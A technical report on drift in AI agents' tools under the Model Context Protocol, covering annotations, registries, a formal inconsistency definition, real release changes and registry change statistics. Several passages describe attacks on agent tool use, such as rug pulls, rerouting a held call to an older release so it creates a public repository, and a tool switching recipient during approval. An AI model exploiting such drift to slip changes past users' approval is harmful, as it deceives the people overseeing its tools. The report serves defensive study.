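# Detecting and Responding to Drift Between the Declared and Observed Behaviour of AI Tools

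## How AI agents choose and call tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts by calling tools, which may be functions, online services, other models or other agents, to get information or change something outside the conversation. The model usually cannot inspect how a tool works, so it relies on the tool's declaration, which is the name, description and other details that the provider has written. Providers change their tools, so a tool that a user approved in March can behave differently by June, whether or not its declaration has changed. This difference is called drift, and how much of it anyone can notice depends on what each party sees during an ordinary call.

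Most measurements of drift concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits when it announced the current version of the specification on 28 July.

The Model Context Protocol has a host, one or more servers, and a client for each server. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and enforces the rules on consent. A server offers tools and runs them when called. Each client is the part of the host that communicates with one server, and for most purposes host and client are a single program. By design, a server receives the information it needs for the job but has no access to the full conversation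 or the other servers. The host also has limited information about a server, because it receives only messages, which contain no code.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a small firm has connected its assistant to an accounting server, and an employee asks whether a customer, Harbour Joinery, has paid its March invoice. Before the model can do anything about the question, the host has to send the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns an entry for each of its tools. Here is an invented one:

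```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "title": "Find an invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice by customer and month. Returns the amount and whether the customer has paid.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer": { "type": "string" },
      "month": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM" }
    },
    "required": ["customer", "month"]
  },
  "annotations": {
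    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the protocol's specification, sets out the fields that describe a tool. The name identifies the tool within its server, and the title is for display. The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types in JSON Schema, a machine-readable format, and an optional output schema does the same for results. Annotations are short labels about the tool's effects. The provider supplies the whole declaration, which consists of these fields and any documentation it publishes elsewhere.

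The host puts the names, descriptions and input schemas into the model's input. The model picks `find_invoice` because the description fits the question. If the description were wrong, nothing else in the list would show it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap*, published in August 2026, notes that a server with a hundred tools takes up space in the model's input before the user has asked anything, and that selection tends to get worse as the list grows. To address this, the maintainers are working on progressive discovery, in which a server starts with a small entry point and reveals more tools as the conversation narrows. A host would then no longer have every declaration when it connects, which is when many users give their approval.

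A user or administrator approves a server when connecting it, and the host can ask for approval again before individual calls. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, since a call can send private data out. These protections are optional, and many hosts omit them. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. In such a deployment, an operator may approve a server once and never review its calls.

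To call the tool, the model produces its name and two arguments, "Harbour Joinery" and "2026-03", and the host sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code, which may query a database, pass the question to another company's service or copy the customer's name into a log. The protocol does not require the server to disclose any of this. The host receives a text result, such as "Invoice 1183: £640, unpaid", and adds it to the model's input. The model then answers the employee.

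If the tool has an output schema, the host can check the result against it. The specification requires servers to conform to their schemas and recommends that hosts verify that they do. This check catches a missing amount or a word where a number belongs, but not an incorrect amount, such as £460 instead of £640. A tool can also collect data that isn't in its input schema, because a server may respond to a call by requesting more information, such as a username, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached.

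### Annotations and their status

MCP has four optional annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. Each is true or false and has a default that the host should assume if the provider leaves it out.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | True | Show a warning if true |
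| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Scrutinise the output if true |

A host that follows the defaults will treat a tool without annotations as one that can modify and destroy things, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches the outside world. `find_invoice` is labelled read-only and closed, and it omits the other two labels because they matter mainly for tools that modify something. These cautious defaults are less effective in practice. The Model Context Protocol post reports that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

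The provider writes a tool's annotations, and they may not have been checked by anyone else. A tool can be annotated as read-only and still delete files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# SDK, adds that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

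During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, questioned why annotations should exist at all if a host cannot trust them. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification labels every annotation a hint and leaves each host to decide how much weight to give it, based on what it knows about the server. This works reasonably well for a company that runs its own servers, because it has independent grounds for believing the labels. It can use them to decide which calls need confirmation, and it can combine them with other signals. For a hard guarantee, such as that a tool cannot send data out, the Model Context Protocol post points to network controls and sandboxing instead.

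For everyone else the compromise is less reliable, because it depends on telling trusted servers from untrusted ones, and the same post acknowledges that most hosts treat installation itself as the sign of trust. Once the user clicks "install", the host acts on the tool's unverified label, even though nobody has learned anything new about the tool. Falsely labelling a tool as read-only can also do more harm than falsely labelling it as destructive, because it can remove the prompt that would have stopped a deletion rather than just add an unnecessary one.

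An annotation can also become false when the provider changes the tool's code. The four annotations are currently static parts of the declaration, but the agenda of the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations includes whether to add ones that can change between calls. If these were added, a host that compares declarations over time would have to distinguish permitted variation from drift.

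### Local packages, remote servers and registries

Whether anyone can examine the code behind `find_invoice` depends on where that code runs. A local server is a program on the user's own machine, often a package from a public software library such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A remote server runs on machines that the provider controls, and the host reaches it at a web address.

With a local package, the user has the files. An expert can read them, and they normally stay the same until someone installs a newer version. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* contrasts Cargo, the Rust package manager, which installs a package once, with launchers such as npx, which run an npm package afresh at each invocation. With such a launcher, a restart may bring in new code if the configuration names no version. With a remote server, the provider can replace the code between two calls,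 and the user has no earlier copy to compare with the new one.

Local servers carry a different risk because their code runs on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* warns that one-click installation can execute commands there that the user has not reviewed. A table in Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts and Architecture* summarises the security of local servers as "No exposure", which is fair for network exposure but does not cover this risk.

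Many servers reach users through a registry, a catalogue of servers and how to install or contact them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official MCP registry, which is still in preview, as a repository of metadata. An entry gives the server's name, the location of its package or its web address, and instructions for starting it, but the code is stored elsewhere. Before accepting an entry, the registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. It leaves security scanning to the package libraries and to the marketplaces that build on its records.

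Under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules, a publisher cannot change a version's registry metadata after publishing it. For a package, this fixed entry can point to a particular release. For a remote server, it fixes only the address, and the provider can change what runs there. The registry also does not check that the publisher controls that address. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers*, the publisher of `com.example/weather` proves control of the domain example.com, but the server's web address may be on another domain. An unchanged entry for a remote server is therefore very weak evidence that the tool still behaves as it did.

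### How an approval outlasts what the user approved

The firm in the example approved an accounting server and perhaps a tool named `find_invoice`. If the host recorded only their names, almost anything else about the server or tool can change and the approval will still apply. The specification explicitly allows a server's tool list to change over time, and researchers have measured how often some servers' lists change.

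An MCP server that has declared support for change notices should send one when its tool list changes, to hosts that have opened a channel for them. In the specification's example, the notice contains only a protocol version and the notice's name. It doesn't identify which tool changed or how, so the host has to request the list again and compare it with an earlier record, such as a fingerprint or a pin. The rule covers only changes to the list, so a provider who rewrites the code of `find_invoice` without changing its declaration has nothing to announce.

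Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the sessions that tied a series of requests together, and moved change notices to a single stream on which hosts opt in to each type of notice. A server may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to another, though the list may still depend on the caller's permissions, and it should return the tools in a consistent order. These last two rules were meant to help with caching and scale, but they also make tool lists easier to compare. Two hosts with the same permissions that ask at the same time should get the same list, so a mismatch is worth investigating.

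The revision also requires every tool list to include `ttlMs`, the time in milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the design record for this feature, explains that many hosts and servers had trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notices need, and that a list gave no sign of how stable it was. The time is only a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) states that servers may change the underlying data before that time runs out. The model can then choose tools from an old description while the server runs new code.

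McCaffrey judged the risk of a malicious server setting an excessively long cache time to be minimal, because hosts can ignore the hint. However, the client in the official Python kit follows the hint by default, up to a cap of 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A host with the standard settings could therefore keep using a declaration for up to a day after the server had replaced it, unless it received a notice or asked for a fresh copy.

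The July text remains current. The Model Context Protocol roadmap, updated on 16 November, moved the target for the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the November draft keeps the July wording on tool lists, change notices and annotations. The roadmap also plans support for ETags, a web convention in which a server attaches a version label to a response, and specifically lists tool call results as a use for them. A host could then notice a new label without comparing contents, but it would still depend on the server to label its responses accurately.

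A host will eventually fail to refresh a tool list, so its developers have to decide beforehand whether tool calls should still go ahead. Failing closed means refusing a call when a check fails or cannot be completed, and failing open means letting it proceed. If the list were unavailable, an assistant that fails closed would stop looking up invoices even if the invoice tool still worked, while one that fails open would carry on with a description that may be out of date. The Model Context Protocol caching rules let a host fail open by continuing to use an expired list if an error prevents it from fetching a new one. The client in the Python kit is stricter and never returns an expired list after a failed refresh. It passes the error to the application, whose developer decides whether the call goes ahead.

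## What counts as drift

A tool has drifted if, since the user approved it, its behaviour or declaration has come to differ from a reference, meaning an earlier or independent record of the tool. A host can detect the change only by comparing the tool with this reference. The reference can be the tool's declaration, a saved copy of the definition the user approved, or the tool's responses at the time of approval. The choice affects what counts as drift, because a tool can differ from one of these records and still match the others.

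Suppose `find_invoice` had a bug when the small firm approved it in March. The code ignored bank transfers, so the tool kept reporting Harbour Joinery's invoice as unpaid after the money had arrived. According to the description, the tool returns whether the customer has paid, so the description was wrong from the start. If the bug is still there in June, the tool is misdescribed but hasn't drifted, because nothing about it has changed.

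Suppose the provider fixes the bug in June but doesn't change the tool's description. The same question about the same invoice now gets a different answer, although no money has moved. The tool has drifted from its March responses, even though its definition is still identical to the saved copy. This drift has made its behaviour match its description for the first time.

Comparing a tool's behaviour with its description shows whether the description is accurate today, but not when it became accurate or inaccurate. Comparing the tool's current definition with a saved one reveals any edit to the text, but nothing about the code. Comparing new responses with old ones can reveal a change in the code, but not which response is right.

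Comparing a tool's behaviour with its current declaration alone can also miss drift. If a provider changes the code and rewrites the declaration to match, the two agree both before and after the change. Only the saved copy of the earlier declaration or the old responses would show that the firm had approved something else.

### A formal definition of inconsistency

The most careful definition of a mismatch between description and behaviour comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is what the model can see, namely the tool's name, input schema and description, and C is the code. From D they derive the functions that the provider claims (Φ_claim) and the effects on the outside world that the provider discloses (Ψ_claim). From C they derive the actual functions and effects (Φ_act and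 Ψ_act). A tool is inconsistent under this condition:

```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

A tool's behaviour counts as drift if its actual functions differ from the claimed ones, or if it has an effect that the provider didn't disclose. The definition is deliberately stricter about functions than about effects. The provider must describe the functions exactly, but may disclose effects that never happen. For example, if a provider warns that a tool may delete files, the tool is still consistent when it deletes none.

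Shi and colleagues divide inconsistency into seven types and illustrate them all with a tool that searches for files.

| Type | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Actual functions include the claimed ones and more | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | Claimed functions include the actual ones and more | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
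| Misclaimed functionality | Claimed and actual functions have nothing in common | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description fits no single function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a set threshold | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
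| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes the system lastingly | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

The types overlap. A tool that makes undisclosed searches of cloud storage also sends the query to an outside service, so the behaviour could count as undeclared functionality or data leakage. Shi and colleagues accept that types can occur together and count each case under a primary type.

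Ambiguity fits the formula least well, because a description like "Process local files" gives no definite set of claimed functions to compare with the actual ones. It also makes drift harder to see, because the description would still be true if the provider replaced the search with a deletion.

The second half of the formula is very strict if taken literally, because almost any program writes a log or opens a network connection, and few descriptions mention it. The three types of undisclosed effect set a more workable standard by covering only large costs, lasting changes and sensitive data.

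The definition also covers only part of the declaration, since D leaves out annotations and documentation published elsewhere. A tool could have an accurate description and a false `readOnlyHint`, and the formula wouldn't count the false label as drift. Similarly, a side effect that a provider mentions only in the release notes is part of the declaration but not of D. Leaving it out arguably suits a model, which never reads the release notes, better than it suits an administrator who does.

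The formula does not include time, so inconsistency and drift are different properties. One of the real tools that Shi and colleagues examined submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description mentions a prompt that asks the user to approve each order, but the code submits the order directly. The developers may never have built the prompt, or they may have removed it in a later version without updating the description. Only the second case is drift, and one copy of the code can't show which happened. For the same reason, the percentage of tools that the researchers' automated checker flagged as inconsistent (9.93%) does not measure drift.

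### Four combinations of change

A new release can change a tool's declaration, its behaviour, both or neither. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives real examples of most of these cases. Kim and Kang sent identical calls to pairs of official releases and used local recorders to capture what each release tried to do, so the tests created nothing in real accounts.

| Declaration | Behaviour | Example | Reference that shows the change |
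|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | GitHub MCP Server 1.4.0 to 1.5.0, when creating a repository | None |
| Changed | Unchanged | An operator rewrites the description of a GitHub tool | Approved definition |
| Unchanged | Changed | Git server 2025.11.25 to 2025.12.18; DBHub 0.22.2 to 0.22.6 | Earlier responses or effects |
| Changed | Changed | GitHub MCP Server 1.3.0 to 1.4.0; Azure MCP Server beta.31 to beta.32 | Approved definition, and earlier responses or effects |

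**Declared and observed behaviour both change.** GitHub is a service where developers store code in repositories, and its MCP server lets agents create and edit them. The `create_repository` tool requires only a name. Kim and Kang found that in version 1.3.0, a call that omits the `private` field requests a public repository, which anyone can read. In version 1.4.0, the same call requests a private one. With `private: true`, both versions request a private repository.

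The field's description changed as well. PolicyLayer's *create_repository* reproduces the version 1.3.0 wording as "Whether repo should be private", with no default. The version 1.4.0 documentation from GitHub (2026) adds that the field defaults to true when omitted. The older wording wasn't false, but it gave a model no indication that omitting the field would publish the code.

Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure MCP Server. Version 2.0.0-beta.31 always enabled public network access when an agent created a Redis data store. The next version, beta.32, made public access an option that is off by default. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

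**Only the behaviour changes.** The Model Context Protocol project publishes a reference server for Git, which tracks versions of files. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in two of the server's tools. They passed the caller's argument straight to the Git command line, so Git treated a value such as `--output=/path/to/file` as an instruction to overwrite a file. The repaired server rejects any argument that starts with a hyphen and checks that the argument refers to a real version in the repository.

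The descriptions given to the model are the same before and after the repair, so a host that fetched the tool list again and compared it with the old one would have found no difference. But when Kim and Kang sent one such argument to both releases, version 2025.11.25 created a test file, and version 2025.12.18 refused in all three runs. The NVD entry lists the repaired release as 2025.12.17 and GitLab lists it as 2025.12.18, which could mislead someone who pins a version by number.

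DBHub, which connects agents to databases, is the clearest example of how a change in behaviour can be an improvement. Bytebase's *DBHub* lists a read-only mode among the product's guardrails, and Mintlify's *execute_sql* documents a `readonly = true` setting that restricts the tool to read-only operations. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 still changed the database with that mode on. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call with a read-only error in all five runs.

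The cause seems to have been a crude check. According to the DBHub documentation on Mintlify, the server checks whether the first keyword of a database command is on a list of permitted keywords. For SQLite databases, the list includes `pragma`. A PRAGMA command can read a setting or assign a new value to it, and Kim and Kang trace the change between releases to these assignments.

DBHub's behaviour at first differed from its declaration and later drifted into agreement with it. A host that treated every change from old responses as a threat would flag the repair. If it then pinned version 0.22.2, it would keep the flaw.

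**Only the declaration changes.** The GitHub server lets whoever runs it replace any tool's description, without changing the code, by placing a configuration file beside the program. The option is also used for translations. A host that compared definitions would still be right to report the new text, because the model chooses tools by their descriptions. The tool would do the same thing when called, but the agent might call it in different situations.

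Most real edits are less clear-cut. In October 2025, GitHub merged several code review tools into one, `pull_request_review_write`, which takes the operation as an argument (GitHub, 2025). The old operations remained available, so in one sense only the declaration changed. But if a host grants permission by tool name, allowing this one tool now permits creating, submitting and deleting reviews.

**Neither the declaration nor the behaviour changes.** Versions 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 of the GitHub server are different program files, so their fingerprints would differ. But the two give the model identical descriptions, and both make a repository private when the call omits the field that sets visibility. A finding of unchanged behaviour covers only the behaviour examined. Kim and Kang examined only repository creation closely, so the two versions may still differ elsewhere.

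### Drift in reverse and drift during a call

Kim and Kang use their own term, schema-epoch drift, for something narrower than drift in general. It occurs when an agent forms a call under one version of a tool and another version runs it with a different security effect. They mostly tested moves from a newer version to an older one. In their release tests, the agent formed the call for the newer version and the older one received it, as happens when an operator undoes an update. With the GitHub server, an agent that correctly left out `private` to get a private repository under the newer version would get a public one from the older version.

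A tool can show its old and new behaviour at the same time. Large services run many copies of a server behind one address and update them gradually. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind a load balancer, which distributed incoming calls among them at random. Whenever a call formed for the new version reached an old copy, it requested a public repository. To the host, such a tool would appear to drift back and forth within an afternoon.

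The interval can also be very short. In another experiment, Kim and Kang built an artificial tool whose description specified a default recipient. A hosted model prepared a call that relied on the default, and while the call waited for permission, the tool switched to a different recipient. All 12 held calls went to the new recipient. The text of the calls did not change, so a user who checked only the arguments before clicking "allow" would not have seen the switch.

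### Hard cases

Many differences between two responses have nothing to do with drift. A small piece of notation helps to separate them. Write a call as

```
(y, e) = f(x, s, r)
```

where x is the input, s is the state of whatever the tool consults, r is any randomness, y is the response and e stands for the effects. Drift in behaviour is a change in f. A new value of s or r can change the response without any drift.

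A weather tool that reports 14 degrees on Monday and 9 on Tuesday has new data, so only s has changed. If it starts reporting in Fahrenheit without notice, f has changed. Kim and Kang draw a similar distinction. Their method deals with how a server interprets a request and leaves changes in the underlying application data to other mechanisms.

The line between data and behaviour isn't always this clear. *Tool Behavior Drift*, a tianpan.co blog post on agents in production, gives the example of a search tool that starts ranking results by date instead of relevance. This is drift, but adding documents without changing the ranking is not, even though both changes produce a different list for an old query. The post also describes a hypothetical location tool that used to take "Springfield" to mean the most populous city of that name and now picks the nearest. The host would receive correct coordinates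 for a real Springfield both times.

One of Kim and Kang's cases falls between the two. OpenClaw is a server with a tool for listing tasks. A model called the tool from an empty session, but after a reconnection the call reached a different session and returned a task from there, in all three runs. The tool's declaration and the arguments were the same. It seems better to count the choice of session as part of f, because the user had given the agent one task list to read and the call read another, though one could also say that the tool only read different data.

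A tool built on a language model will often word its summary of the same letter differently each time, so two different summaries are no evidence of drift. The tool has drifted if the distribution of its responses changes, meaning how often it produces each kind of answer. Suppose a provider swaps the model behind a tool that sorts emails into urgent and routine, and the share of routine emails marked urgent rises from 3% to 7%. The tool has drifted, even though the old version could have given any one of the new version's answers. A reference for such a tool therefore has to include many responses and allow for natural variation.

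**A reworded error message.** If `find_invoice` used to return "Customer not found" and now returns "No such customer", then f has changed and the tool has drifted. A model would read both messages the same way, but a script that looks for the exact words would fail. Azure's developers made a similar change to an input when they renamed a storage tool's option from `account-name` to `account` for consistency, and Azure's *Release History* lists this as a breaking change. The tool still creates storage accounts, but calls in the old form no longer fit its declaration.

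It is simpler to count a trivial difference, such as a renamed message, as drift and judge its importance separately. Excluding trivial differences from the definition would require knowing in advance what every user depends on.

**A new side effect behind identical responses.** Here e changes but y does not, so comparing responses does not reveal the change. According to the same Azure history, the developers added telemetry (automatic reporting of how people use a program) to tool calls, which is probably harmless. The tianpan.co post gives the hypothetical example of a record-creation tool that starts sending a notification email for each new record. An agent that creates 400 records overnight could then send 400 unwanted emails.

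Worse effects can go unnoticed in the same way. *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their databases. In a live test, a request to its read-only tool returned an ordinary success message for a query, but a direct check of the database showed that the request had also renamed a table. The entry shows that a tool's responses can be a poor guide to its effects, but it isn't evidence of drift because it doesn't establish that this behaviour appeared after anyone had approved the tool.

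Whether a tool has departed from its declaration depends on how much the declaration commits the provider to. In September 2026, AWS reported that callers could bypass the read-only mode of its MySQL server by hiding statements in comments. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls that mode "a best-effort safeguard" and names the database account's permissions as the effective boundary. Read generously, that wording allows for a safeguard that sometimes fails. But most administrators who switch on a read-only mode would expect it to block all writes, and AWS did treat the bypass as a security issue. Comparing a tool's current responses or effects with its old ones avoids this argument, because it doesn't require interpreting what the provider meant.

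### Malice and loss of quality

The definition of drift does not refer to intent. The behaviour changes in the GitHub, Azure, Git and DBHub releases all made the tools safer, but they still count as drift. A rug pull, in which a provider makes a malicious change after users have approved a tool, is also drift, and the two kinds of change may look alike from the outside at first. A tool that was malicious when the user approved it and has not changed since has not drifted, so even a perfect drift detector would not flag it.

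An attacker can also exploit drift without writing any malicious code. Kim and Kang describe an attacker who controls how calls reach the GitHub server. While a call awaits approval, the attacker removes the copies running version 1.4, so the call goes to version 1.3 and creates a public repository. Both versions are legitimate releases, and inspecting their code would reveal no attack.

Drift is also separate from loss of quality. A provider may improve its search results by favouring recent documents and thereby harm an agent whose instructions assume that the first result is the most relevant. Likewise, a team that relied on the old GitHub default to publish open-source projects would find its new repositories private after the update. Quality can also fall without drift. If the small firm begins to invoice in euros and `find_invoice` still puts a pound sign before every amount, the answers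 are worse because the firm has changed, while the tool has stayed the same since March.

A change with a good explanation still counts as drift. Kim and Kang trace the new GitHub default to a public proposal that the server's developers accepted on 15 June 2026, two days before version 1.4.0 came out. Anyone who noticed the new behaviour could match it to that record, so the drift is explained. But a firm that approved version 1.3.0 had approved a tool with a different default.

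## How often tools change after release

The official MCP registry keeps every version of an entry that a publisher submits, which makes it a convenient place to count changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. More than half of the servers had only one version. For the other 8,900, Kraishan compared the description, packages, and web addresses of remote servers in each version with those in the next.

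Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three fields. Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its text or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. The table lists the most common kinds of change, and a server can appear in several rows.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
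| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions. They are silent only in that nobody notifies users who installed the previous version. The publisher submits the new version to the registry, where anyone can read it.

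The 370 servers that moved to a different hostname (the part of a web address that identifies the machine) are more worrying, because users' data may now go to a machine that someone else controls. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and thinks most were routine migrations, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry. A host that looks up the address again will follow the move in either case, while one that saved the old address will keep calling the old machine.

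Servers that changed also tended to do so early, with a median time to first change of zero days. Kraishan infers that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This seems too strong, because the median excludes servers that never changed. Few users install a server on the day it first appears, so a typo corrected within an hour of publication probably misleads few people.

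None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. The provider of the small firm's accounting server could add a tool that deletes invoices without changing any of the fields that Kraishan compared. The 51.1% figure therefore measures changes to catalogue entries. It includes many rewordings that don't affect any tool, and it excludes any change in behaviour that leaves the entry unchanged.

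Kraishan also used a pattern-based scanner to check the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among the 6,699 servers that had both scanned code and several versions, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. At that ratio, if 10% of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, about 25% of those with silent changes would.

This is a correlation, and Kraishan suggests that both silent changes and weaknesses come from immature development practices. Code size could also explain some of it, because large projects plausibly publish more versions and give a scanner more lines to match. The 2.96 figure doesn't adjust for size. Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that only 56% were real. Silent change might help an auditor decide which servers to examine first, but it isn't evidence that the changes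 introduced the weaknesses.

### The 89-day panel

A census taken on one date shows little about how quickly an approved entry goes out of date. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, when the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, computed one fingerprint of each whole entry and another of its description. This description is the registry's own summary of the server, limited to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

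Bharti then took all the servers present on a given date and counted how many changed at least once in the days that followed. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable, because three groups of servers followed over separate periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures depend on the registry's early months, when it was much smaller.

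| Days after the start | Entries changed, predicted by compounding | Entries changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The second column shows what happens if someone starts from the daily rate of change. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to reason that 98.535% of entries survive each day unchanged, and to multiply that share by itself 30 times:

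```
1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 1 − 0.642 = 0.358
```

Compounding the daily rate assumes that an entry that changed yesterday is no more likely than any other to change today. If 15 servers in a registry of 1,000 publish a new version every day and the other 985 never change, the daily rate is 1.5%. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives an estimate that about 36% of the servers will have changed, but the true figure is still 1.5%, because the same 15 servers change every time.

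The real registry has the same problem, though it is less extreme. Bharti counted 15,805 changes among the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots to follow. All of the changes came from 4,652 servers, and the other 75.2% never changed during the 89 days. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61.2% of the changes.

If a firm approved a server a month ago, there is about a 12% chance that the server's entry has changed since. The daily rate is more useful to someone who has to review every change across the registry, because it includes repeated changes to the same entry. Descriptions alone changed an average of 38.7 times a day over the last 30 days of the panel.

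### Why past changes are a poor guide to where to look

If a small group of servers makes most of the changes, an auditor with limited time might recheck only that group. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 days, and again on the first 60. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught 19.3% and 21.5%, respectively, of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. For changes to any part of the entry, the figures were somewhat higher, at 26% and 29%.

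The result for descriptions is poor because very few servers had any record of change to rank. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description. A 5% budget covers 609 rechecks, so the auditor could recheck nearly all of those servers, but the remaining four-fifths of the changes would come almost entirely from servers with no history of change. Descriptions don't change at random, though. Among servers listed throughout the panel, 13.8% of those whose description changed in the first half changed it again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others.

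New servers make this worse, because a ranking cannot include a server that hasn't been published yet. Roughly half of the description changes came from servers published after the ranking was made, so the ranking caught only about 9% to 12% of all changed descriptions. New servers also change the most. In one group that Bharti could follow from the start, changes of any kind fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

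Bharti's alternative is to recheck a description whenever its fingerprint changes and to sweep the whole registry periodically. At the registry's size in July, rechecking changed descriptions would take about 39 checks a day, and a weekly sweep would average about 2,700 a day. Before Bharti adopted this approach, 747 of 18,543 verdicts on the scanner's public site referred to text that the registry no longer showed. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry.

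### Reconciling the two studies

Most of the gap between the census figure of 51.1% and the panel figure of 11.9% comes from their different denominators. Kraishan excluded servers with only one version, which cannot have changed their entries, while Bharti included them. Dividing Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers by all 21,643 gives 21.0%, close to the 24.8% of servers that changed at some point during Bharti's 89 days.

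The two figures still measure slightly different things. Bharti counted a change in any field, whereas Kraishan compared three. Kraishan's versions also span up to eleven months, which gives a server more time to change. This probably explains why Kraishan's figure for descriptions is higher, at 15.0% of all servers against 6.9% after 89 days in the panel.

Neither researcher called a tool or asked a running server for its tool list, so neither can say how often tools' behaviour drifts. The registry is also a poor guide to whether a server is still running, because a listing can outlast the service it describes. Only 133 servers (0.7%) had gone from the registry by the end of the panel, but studies of servers elsewhere found much higher losses. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested remote servers from the hosting platform Smithery every week and found that the share that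 worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the public internet for MCP servers and found that 41.6% of those confirmed in one run had disappeared by the next, within three days. These are different populations from the registry, and some of Padilla's servers may have been short-lived experiments.

### Changes that the registry does not record

Researchers who install old releases can see the tool definitions that the registry lacks. Liu and colleagues did this for 515 servers published on npm, with 9,273 versions in total. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and removed another 22.1%. This is much more change than the registry entries suggest, although the sample covers only packages that the researchers could get to run.

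Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, studied only input schemas. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, compared each release with the next, and found 1,197 cases in which a tool in both releases had a different schema. In 580 of these cases, every old call remained valid, so a developer would call the change compatible. However, 412 of these compatible changes allowed the agent to send something new.

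Usually the added argument is harmless, such as a limit on the number of results. One exception is in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. A firm that had written a rule about which commands are safe in one shell could no longer rely on that rule. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that, like `shell`, affects what a tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs.

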